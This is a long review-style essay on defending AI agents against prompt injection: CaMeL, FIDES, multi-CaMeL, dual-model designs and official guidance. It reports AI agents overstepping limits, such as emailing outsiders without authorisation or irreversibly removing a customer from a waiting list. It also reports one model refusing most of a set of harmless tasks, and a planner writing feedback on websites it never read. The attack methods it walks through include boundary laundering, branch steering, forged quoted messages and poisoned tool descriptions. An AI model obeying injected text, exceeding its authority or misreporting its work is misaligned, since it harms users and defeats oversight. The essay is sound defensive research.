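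Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads, searches and sends mail. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to real private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a task. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

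The rule can fail in a system with several agents if it is applied to each one separately. In the office system, the web-reading agent and the mail agent each seem to comply, but together they have all three properties. The rule therefore has to apply to all the components that share information as a whole. Someone would then have to approve every email, harmless or not, that the system sends after reading a web page.

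### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six patterns for agents that are restricted but still useful.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing through tool results |
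| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Give a wrong answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
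| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Change the values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps taken before the deletion |

Map-reduce suits an agent that collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call checks each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could do the same by sending a fake invoice. *From Models to Services* describes a related design called RobustRAG, which uses each retrieved passage to answer the question separately and then combines the answers, so that a limited number of corrupted passages provably can't change the result.

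Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the patterns to ten kinds of application. A customer service chatbot could use the action selector, which is simple and very strict. Only the dual LLM pattern fitted a software engineering agent.

### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes information between them.

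If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model, stores the reply as $VAR2 and, when the privileged model instructs it to, displays $VAR2 to the user. The privileged model can therefore handle the email without receiving its text. It can receive the quarantined model's output only if code can verify that output, such as a category from a fixed list.

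Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

The design also has a flaw that Willison had not noticed, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out two years later. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

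### The office task under CaMeL

Google DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on its inputs and their labels.

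Suppose a single CaMeL agent does the whole office job, and the user asks it to email a summary of the venue's terms to a colleague called Tom.

1. **The plan.** The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes something like this:

```
page = read_page("the venue's site")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the booking terms", page)
address = find_contact("Tom")
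send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

2. **The quarantined reader.** The interpreter fetches the page and gives it to the quarantined model. Suppose the planted request hijacks that model completely. It still has no tools, so all it can do is return text, which the interpreter stores as `summary`.
3. **The labels.** The interpreter labels `page` as coming from the venue's website. It gives `summary` the same label, because the program computed `summary` from `page`. The label on `address` names the user's contacts as the source.
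4. **The policy check.** The policy for sending email might require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message. Tom's address is in the contacts and the page is public, so the interpreter sends the email.

The attack fails because no line of the program opens the user's files, and the web page can't add one. The fixed plan is enough to stop this attack, so the policy doesn't have to block anything.

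The policy matters when the task itself involves private data, as with emailing the signed form to the venue. An action monitor can't detect that the web page supplied the attacker's address, and CaMeL's privileged model wouldn't detect it either. But the interpreter has labelled the address as coming from a website, so the policy blocks the email and the system can prompt the user to decide what to do.

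It would also stop the email if the address were genuine, because both addresses would carry the same label. The user has to tell them apart, and people who approve many requests stop reading them closely. The operator could avoid some of these requests by adding a rule that trusts addresses on a list of approved suppliers, but someone has to write the rule and keep the list up to date. CaMeL's designers acknowledge both burdens, and Willison is "deeply nervous" about any system that asks ordinary users to think about security policies.

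CaMeL checks its policies only as each tool call comes up, so a long task can fail at its last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before anything runs. The system converts the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take, and a model checker (a program that searches such diagrams) looks for a path that breaks a rule. The rules can cover a whole task. For instance, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects any computer from the network. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the offending path and the privileged model revises the plan. Because the diagram simplifies loops, the checker may reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values can still be checked only when the program runs.

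### What exactly does CaMeL guarantee?

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee, control-flow integrity, as a requirement that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's branches the program takes, but can't add a new branch. CaMeL's other guarantee is that the interpreter enforces the operator's policies on every tool call.

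Neither guarantee depends on how well the quarantined model resists injection, so an attacker gains nothing against them by rewording the text. They do depend on several other things:

- The user's request, the system prompt and the tool descriptions must contain no hostile text. A user who pastes an attacker's article into the request exposes the privileged model to it.
- Every tool call must go through the interpreter.
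- The labels must be right. If an attacker can get an address into the user's contacts, the policy will trust it.
- The policies must rule out what the operator wants to rule out.
- The interpreter must work correctly.

CaMeL's interpreter doesn't fully meet the last condition. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a flaw that other researchers found in how it tracks indirect influence. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a merger. If the email doesn't mention one, the variable can keep its trusted label even though its value depended on the email. Developers can fix this in ordinary code, and the fix would hold however an attacker worded the email.

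Architectural isolation also doesn't guarantee a good plan. The privileged model can misunderstand the user and plan the wrong actions even without an attacker.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A plan written in advance works best if the request already determines the steps. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls such a task data independent, meaning that one sequence of tool calls and one final response would work whatever the data is. Sending someone the top three emails is data independent, but completing the tasks due today on a to-do list is not, because the agent has to read the list to find out what to do.

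Costa and colleagues built FIDES, Microsoft's system for handling both kinds of task. It uses information-flow control, an old technique that attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict where that data can go. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read it. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document, and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may read a summary of the two.

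The planning model in FIDES works one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the model has already read, FIDES hides it in a variable. The model can read the variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, so the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments.

FIDES can also safely reveal a small amount of information to the planning model. Suppose the user asks it to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A quarantined model outputs yes or no, and the planning model receives only that output. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, which go straight to the calendar without passing through the planning model. A single yes or no can't carry an instruction, but a hostile email can still cause a false calendar event.

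Costa and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, leaving out the yes-or-no feature because few tasks needed it. The table also includes a simpler agent that hides all untrusted results and never opens them. The averages weight the four environments equally.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
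| Ordinary, no policies | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| Hides all untrusted results, no policies | 0 | 48% | 43% | 57% | 38% | 47% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 61% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

Policies stopped every attack even on the ordinary agent, so the benefit of FIDES is that it completes more tasks under the same policies. It completed 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent, which Costa and colleagues report as a gain of 8%. Its completion rate was still 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no protection, and only slightly better than that of the much simpler agent that hides everything. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 points to 16.

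The zeros also depend on a manual review, in which Costa and colleagues excluded some attacks that the benchmark had counted as successful, including ones that changed what the agent wrote but not which tools it used.

More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks depended on data, compared with 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks. Many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Prompt injection relies on the same behavior, so the policy blocked these tasks by design. A better model wouldn't change this, because the user has delegated authority to a file that the system treats as untrusted. To allow these tasks, the operator would have to label the file as trusted or ask the user to approve each action.

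FIDES and CaMeL each handle one request at a time in these tests. *SPA* (2026) applies similar controls to agents that keep working across several requests and includes a version of AgentDojo for testing them.

### Secure agents in an insecure system

The real office system has three agents, and giving each one CaMeL would not be enough. The orchestrator's interpreter would label the web-reading agent's report as untrusted and hide it from the orchestrator's privileged model. But the orchestrator's program could still insert the report into the mail agent's task, which the mail agent's privileged model reads as trusted text. That model could then write a plan that opens the files.

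Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and demonstrate it with three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the agents to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database made the notification agent also email the applicants' details to an outsider. The orchestrator and the database agent followed the same plans as they did without the attack, so checking either plan would not have revealed it.

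They also prove that the problem is general. In any hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan if the agents can use one tool's output in their instructions to another agent.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every message to a sub-agent into a plain-language task, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and a set of variables, which that model can use but not read. The interpreter rejects any task whose wording depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels when they are passed on. The mail agent would receive an instruction to send the enclosed summary to the enclosed address. The summary's label would still identify the venue's website, whereas a signature on the message would have identified only the orchestrator.

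Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. They configured no policies, so the results measure only the effect of fixing the plans. In the table, "single" means each agent runs CaMeL separately.

| Model | Attack success: none | Single | Multi | Tasks completed: none | Single | Multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
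| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

All the attacks that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them. Claude Fable 5's completion rates are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. It completed 91% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84% with either version of CaMeL.

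GPT-5.5 lost almost a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do, although Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss as modest for the strongest models. It gained nothing in this test because none of the attacks worked on it anyway. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and trained attackers have done far better than fixed ones against other recent models. The reason to accept such a loss is therefore to protect against attackers that this benchmark doesn't include. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's completion rate from 88% to 80% and Fable 5's from 88% to 68%, so the loss can be large even for a strong model.

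The completion rates may even be too high. In one published run that Peters-Gill and colleagues present as a completed task, the user asked the system to give two people feedback based on their websites. The privileged model couldn't read the sites, so it wrote the feedback in advance, praising the "clean design" of a page that contained little more than its owner's email address.

Most of the failures examined happened because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In others, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the orchestrator's program continued without detecting the mismatch.

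The guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each sub-agent has one parent. It doesn't cover agents that talk to one another as equals or share a memory, although Peters-Gill and colleagues think the same principle should apply to them, that text shouldn't become more trusted by passing from one agent to another.

### Agents that operate a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the privileged model plan everything in advance for an agent that clicks and types, even though such an agent normally looks at the screen before each action. The plan includes branches for everything the model predicts might happen. At each step, a quarantined vision model examines the screen and returns the position of a button or the answer to a question, such as whether a cookie notice is covering the page. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches,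 compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

The paper tests the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without isolation, the isolated version completed 28% with its first plan. The paper's abstract reports 57%, which counts a task as completed if any of five plans worked. A real system would need some way to tell which of the five had worked.

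The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small models. This figure compares the ordinary UI-TARS agent's score of 24.4% with the isolated version's 29.0%, which counts the best of three plans. On the first plan alone, the isolated version's score works out to about 22%, slightly below the ordinary agent's.

Isolation raised token use to 1.9 times that of the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used about 30 times as many tokens, because it called the planning model again at every step with the full history.

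Fixing the plan prevents an attacker from adding actions, but not from influencing which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the vision model returns the advertisement's position and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. A policy is little help because the same "click" call might close a window or make a purchase.

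Foerster and colleagues tried two more checks. One compared the vision model's answers with the page's underlying code, and the other asked independent models to confirm them. Attacks got past both. Attackers have more trouble steering an agent whose plan is specific. Redirecting a bank transfer might require several coordinated deceptions, while an attack using a fake cookie notice requires only one.

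### What stays possible

The simplest remaining attack is to make the agent report something false. In the office system, the hijacked quarantined model could write that the deposit is refundable when it isn't. Every check would pass, and the mail agent would send the false statement to the right colleague. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the message body to be trusted too, but then the agent could never send anyone a summary of a web page.

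An attacker can also put wrong data into an action the user requested, such as a false meeting time or payment amount. Policies can protect the most important fields, as CaMeL's did for the recipient. They work best when the operator has a trusted value to use instead. If the only record of an amount is an invoice from a stranger, the label can show that the amount is untrusted but not whether it is correct.

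Some information can also leak through channels the policy permits. FIDES prevents private data from flowing directly to people who shouldn't have it, but an observer can still infer things from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent opens a public web page only when a private email mentions a merger, the page's owner can learn about the merger from the visit. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee, but it would rule out almost any outside action after the agent had read something private. CaMeL had a similar leak because, unlike Multi-CaMeL, it retried failed programs, and the pattern of failures could reveal information.

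The text that reaches the user can also be an attack. Willison describes a summary that includes the user's private data as a block of scrambled text and promises a funny picture if they paste it into a certain website. The controller can block links and images from unapproved sites, but it can't stop the user from copying text by hand. Willison generally distrusts AI filters against prompt injection but thinks one might be useful here, because it would only have to warn the user and could err on the side of caution.

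## Is protection outside the model necessary, and who disagrees?

Isolation would prevent even a strong model from completing many of the tasks it can do now, so operators need a good reason to accept it. The usual reason is an argument with four premises:

1. Models judge who is speaking, and so whom to obey, by cues that an attacker can imitate.
2. Training lowers the rate at which attacks succeed, but nobody knows how high the rate could go against a better attacker.
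3. Attackers can try again.
4. Agents take some actions that nobody can undo.

If all four hold, whatever prevents those actions has to be somewhere the attacker's text can't reach. Most filters and monitors therefore can't be the last line of defence, because the attacker's text can influence them too. Operators don't have to isolate everything, since they can also leave out the dangerous tool.

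### How strong are the premises?

The impersonation tests and role probes support the first premise well, but only for today's models. Edelman and colleagues' two-layer transformer shows that a model could in principle identify every sender correctly. The argument would still hold for such a model, because the model could treat a stranger's false claim as true, or identify the right instruction and then violate it, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes did.

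The third premise is true but matters less than the arithmetic of repeated attempts suggests, because successes tend to cluster in particular tasks and attackers often get no feedback on their failures. The fourth premise is clearly true of a sent email or a leaked password, but not of an edit to a file with a saved earlier version, which limits the conclusion's scope.

The second premise is the weakest. Adaptive attackers have repeatedly beaten trained defences, but that doesn't prove the next defence will fail. Pant and colleagues' proof rules out a perfect guarantee for models that process trusted and untrusted text together, but it allows a failure rate too small to matter. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that nobody can yet verify that a model's failure rate will stay below a given figure against a new attacker. This is enough to justify limits outside the model today, though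 better tests could later overturn that claim.

### Who makes the argument

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a clear statement of the argument, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt. Hardy's confused deputy could be fixed, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was.

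David C therefore advises designers to concentrate on safeguards that don't use a language model, and to assume that the worst case is an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

The post also includes a rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the web-reading agent in the office example would have only the venue's privileges, so it couldn't open the user's files. The rule would also have to cover the orchestrator and the mail agent, because the venue's words reach them through the web-reading agent's report.

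David C also sees some value in softer measures. Marking untrusted text makes attacks harder, and logs of failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

OWASP's guidance recommends enforcing strict limits outside the model. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor at Pillar Security, made a similar case at a conference in June 2026 but warned that outside limits can fail too. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fogel described attacks in which a list of permitted commands helped the attacker because it included the commands the attack needed. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox, so the attacker could still influence the limit. Fogel considers the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two useful for limiting damage but not complete defences, since attacks have worked on agents with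 only two of the three properties.

People who design isolation systems make the strongest claim for limits outside the model. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on FIDES, write that deterministic defences can provably block unsafe actions, but concede that these defences currently seem to have substantial drawbacks.

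Security writer Bruce Schneier has endorsed the diagnosis behind the first premise. In *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) recommended Ye and colleagues' work and quoted its conclusion, which calls for models with better role perception rather than limits outside the model. A reader, Clive Robinson, objected in the comments that perfect role perception is unattainable, because people have never managed it either. He would treat prompt injection like social engineering, which means deceiving people to manipulate them, and mitigate it with existing security mechanisms.

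### What governments advise

The most detailed government advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend isolating risky agents, checking permissions at every request instead of once at the start, and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. They also say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

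The agencies also recommend a clear instruction hierarchy as one measure among many, and warn against relying on any single mechanism. They write that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, which supports the modest version of the second premise.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its advice. NIST said in an earlier edition of its guide to attacks on machine learning that there was "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" for protecting models from adversarial prompts, as Willison (2024) noted in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In January 2026, CAISI (2026), a centre within NIST, asked for information on how to secure agents. It received over 80 substantive replies, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026).

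In November, NIST (2026) published a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. It sets out a taxonomy and common terms to inform later standards, and describes ways to mitigate attacks.

NIST has also given a theoretical reason not to expect a permanent fix. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to AI, and said it supports a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. That approach works well for failures that people can repair, but an update cannot undo an agent's leak of a file. For irreversible actions, the joint guidance from the six agencies is more useful.

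### The case for better models

OpenAI describes the instruction hierarchy as a foundation that becomes more important as models act more independently. Its best argument is that training models to follow the hierarchy also helps with problems that limits outside the model can't address. When a tutoring chatbot gives away an answer or a support chatbot gives dangerous advice, the harm comes from the text itself, so there is no tool call to block. A false summary likewise passes every check in CaMeL. A trained model can also apply a principle to situations that outside limits miss because no one wrote a rule for them, as GPT-5-Mini's improvement on attacks unlike its training tasks shows.

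OpenAI also offers defences besides training. Its coding agent, Codex, can review actions automatically, and its advice on designing agents covers what a hijacked agent could reach. OpenAI and the NCSC disagree less than it first appears, because both would train the model and limit its tools. OpenAI puts more emphasis on what training has achieved, and the NCSC's David C on what it can't rule out.

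Ye and colleagues want a different kind of training, one that gives models genuine role perception. Without it, they predict, defending against injections "will remain a perpetual whack-a-mole game". On this view, each new style of attack would otherwise need its own training.

Willison read the same paper more pessimistically and wrote that it confirms such separation is "not possible". The experiments show only that the tested models don't achieve it. The improvement from Shilov and colleagues' attention gates is a reason to keep trying, though a system with genuine role perception would still need limits outside the model.

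### When outside text should change what the agent does

In its brief on agent security, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, attributes prompt injection to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that this is the wrong distinction. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is real, and an agent that ignores everything in the email will also ignore genuine approvals.

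Outside text can also be more reliable than the user. A user who asks an agent to pay all approved refunds may not know which refunds were approved, but the finance department's records show this. Files that teach an agent a skill, and notes from its earlier work, are meant to guide its behaviour, so treating them only as data would defeat their purpose.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their alternative on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. For instance, a patient's test results may go to their doctor but not to their employer. The theory describes each flow by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may pass. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an agent's actions by the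 same five features. In their terms, a prompt injection misrepresents one of them, such as who sent a request or whether the user approved it.

One test used 4,200 pairs of ordinary business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other said that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Two of Meta's injection detectors could barely tell the versions apart, with AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The test is somewhat unfair to the detectors because they read only the email, and whether the claim was false depended on what the user had authorised.

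Training against injections made one model more likely to send replies the user hadn't asked for. When the user asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B sent a reply about half the time, while a SecAlign version of the same model did so 85–88% of the time. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training covered only crude injections, or assumed that outside text should never lead to an action. That assumption would have conflicted with the system prompt, which sometimes allowed such actions.

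They also prove that an agent faces a trade-off whenever it can't verify a claim. Suppose an honest email and a false one look identical to the agent, and it acts on such emails with probability *q*. Then:

- it carries out a share *q* of the attacks;
- it wrongly refuses a share 1 − *q* of the honest requests.

The share of false claims the agent pays and the share of honest claims it refuses always add up to 1, because it has no way to tell the emails apart. An agent that pays 90% of claims, for example, pays 90% of the false ones and refuses 10% of the honest ones. Training can lower one error rate only by raising the other. A new source of evidence can lower both, such as a record of approvals that the sender can't edit. The proof doesn't show that such indistinguishable cases will always exist. That depends on what the agent can check.

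This supports protection outside the model, but in a different form from a ban on untrusted text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves recommend a system layer that verifies claims against reliable records, and a model trained to judge context. CaMeL could do part of this if its plan looked up the approval in a trusted database before making a payment. Cases without such a record remain hard.

### What their attacks show about outside limits

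Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how far false context could mislead an assistant by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant running on the same model. The user had not authorised the assistant to send anything. The attacking model knew the assistant's system prompt and could revise each email up to 15 times in each of three runs. The attacks succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails.

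The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user in a quoted email thread. In one case, the assistant recognised the original email as an injection but treated the forged quotation in the revised version as something the user had "explicitly stated". The final emails also worked unchanged on two GPT models and a Gemini model 63–93% of the time.

A simple limit outside the model would have stopped all of these attacks. The user had asked the agent only to read, so the harness could have withheld the tool for sending email, and a CaMeL plan would never have called it. These results are therefore strong evidence against relying on the model's judgment, but weaker evidence against isolation. Contextual integrity poses a greater problem for isolation when the user authorises action and leaves the details to the agent.

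Another experiment had no attacker. A colleague's email asked for an internal task that the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed their approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped sending them, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%. The clear instruction helped a great deal, but a harness could enforce this particular rule every time.

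Some rules are harder to put into code because users rarely spell out everything they mean. Models were better at refusing requests outside the scope the user had authorised when they had seen earlier requests within it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 7% of out-of-scope requests with this history, compared with 30% without it. This is a good reason to want models that understand context, though an attacker who can shape the history might make a later request look normal.

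### Could failures become rare enough to accept?

Companies let their staff use email even though they don't expect them to recognise every phishing message. A similar view of agents would accept occasional failures if the work is worth more than the damage. David C allows for this, since the NCSC advises against only those uses that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on how many attacks arrive and how much damage each success does. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report by the security company Check Point, which found that indirect injections made up almost 1% of the prompts it observed in May 2026. At that rate, a company whose agents handle 10,000 prompts a day would face about 100 injections daily. If the agents failed as often as GPT-6 Sol did in OpenAI's test, about three would succeed. The real number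 could be much lower, because many injections in circulation are probably cruder than those in a lab test.

Three successful attacks a day might be acceptable if each one mislabels a support ticket that someone can correct in a minute, but not if each one sends a customer's records to a stranger. Whether an agent needs outside limits therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, and a lower failure rate doesn't remove the need to judge what the agent can do.

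The comparison with employees is also imperfect because agents are more likely to fail together. An email that fools one employee may not fool the next, but thousands of agents can run on the same model, and text that works on one will often work on the others. An average of three successes a day could therefore mean long quiet periods followed by a day on which hundreds of agents fail. Limiting each agent's tools would reduce the damage on such a day.

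### Would outside limits have stopped real failures?

Three cases involving single agents test the argument. Researchers demonstrated the first two, and the third happened in ordinary use without an attacker.

**Files sent out by Microsoft Copilot.** Teaching slides from UT Austin describe EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which one email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out files. According to tianpan.co's *Tool Outputs Are an Untrusted Channel Your Agent Treats as Trusted* (2026), a researcher sent the email, which contained hidden instructions. Copilot combined all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Removing its access to private files after it read a stranger's email would have stopped the theft, but it would also have stopped Copilot from using those files to answer a customer's question. FIDES-style labels would suit this product better because Copilot could read both the email and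 the files, and the harness would block any attempt to send a file's contents to someone without permission to read it.

In April 2025, the security research company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to WhatsApp through MCP. According to SmarterArticles, the user also installed a tool that offered a random fact each day. The tool later changed its own description to include instructions for the agent, which then used the real WhatsApp tool to send the user's message history to the attacker's number. Asking the user to approve each tool didn't help, because the user had already approved WhatsApp.

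This case is harder for isolation because CaMeL's guarantee assumes that tool descriptions contain no hostile text, and here the attack was in a description. The planning model would have read it and could have written the theft into the plan. Two simpler limits would have worked. The harness could have kept the description the user originally approved and asked for approval again if it changed, or let the agent send messages only to the user's contacts.

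The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported in August on an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list. The removal achieved what the user had asked for, but the user had not explicitly approved it, and the agent couldn't reverse it. No one had tampered with the agent's input, so better role perception would not have helped. A fixed plan would not have helped either if the agent had included the removal in it. The system that held the waiting list could have prevented the harm by letting each customer change only their own entry. Requiring the user to approve irreversible changes might also have worked, provided the user read the request.

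A limit outside the model would have prevented the harm in each of the three cases, but no single limit would have worked for all of them. Such limits are also not always in place. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) describes agentic browsers, which let a model browse and act for the user. Poor controls in these browsers allowed data to pass between parts of the system that should have been separate.

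### Where the positions really part

Nearly everyone in this debate thinks that training helps but is not enough for high-stakes actions. One disagreement is whether the weakness is permanent. David C thinks it may be, because a model only predicts the next token, while Ye and colleagues treat it as a failure that researchers might correct. If a model held out for a long time against attackers trained to beat it, that would be evidence against the NCSC's view. It would not show that training is enough for irreversible actions, since a new attacker could still succeed.

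Another disagreement concerns tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads. Designers of isolation systems would rather block some legitimate actions, or ask the user, than let untrusted text authorise anything. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think this gives up too much of what makes agents useful, and want the agent to weigh claims and check the ones it can. Both sides accept that someone will be harmed when claims can't be checked. They disagree about whether it should be honest people whose requests the agent refuses or the victims of false requests it accepts.

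The widest gap is between official advice and current practice. The six agencies would restrict agents to low-risk work until testing improves, while companies already give them access to email, source code and customer records. Fogel said most organisations are deploying agents "faster than they can govern them".
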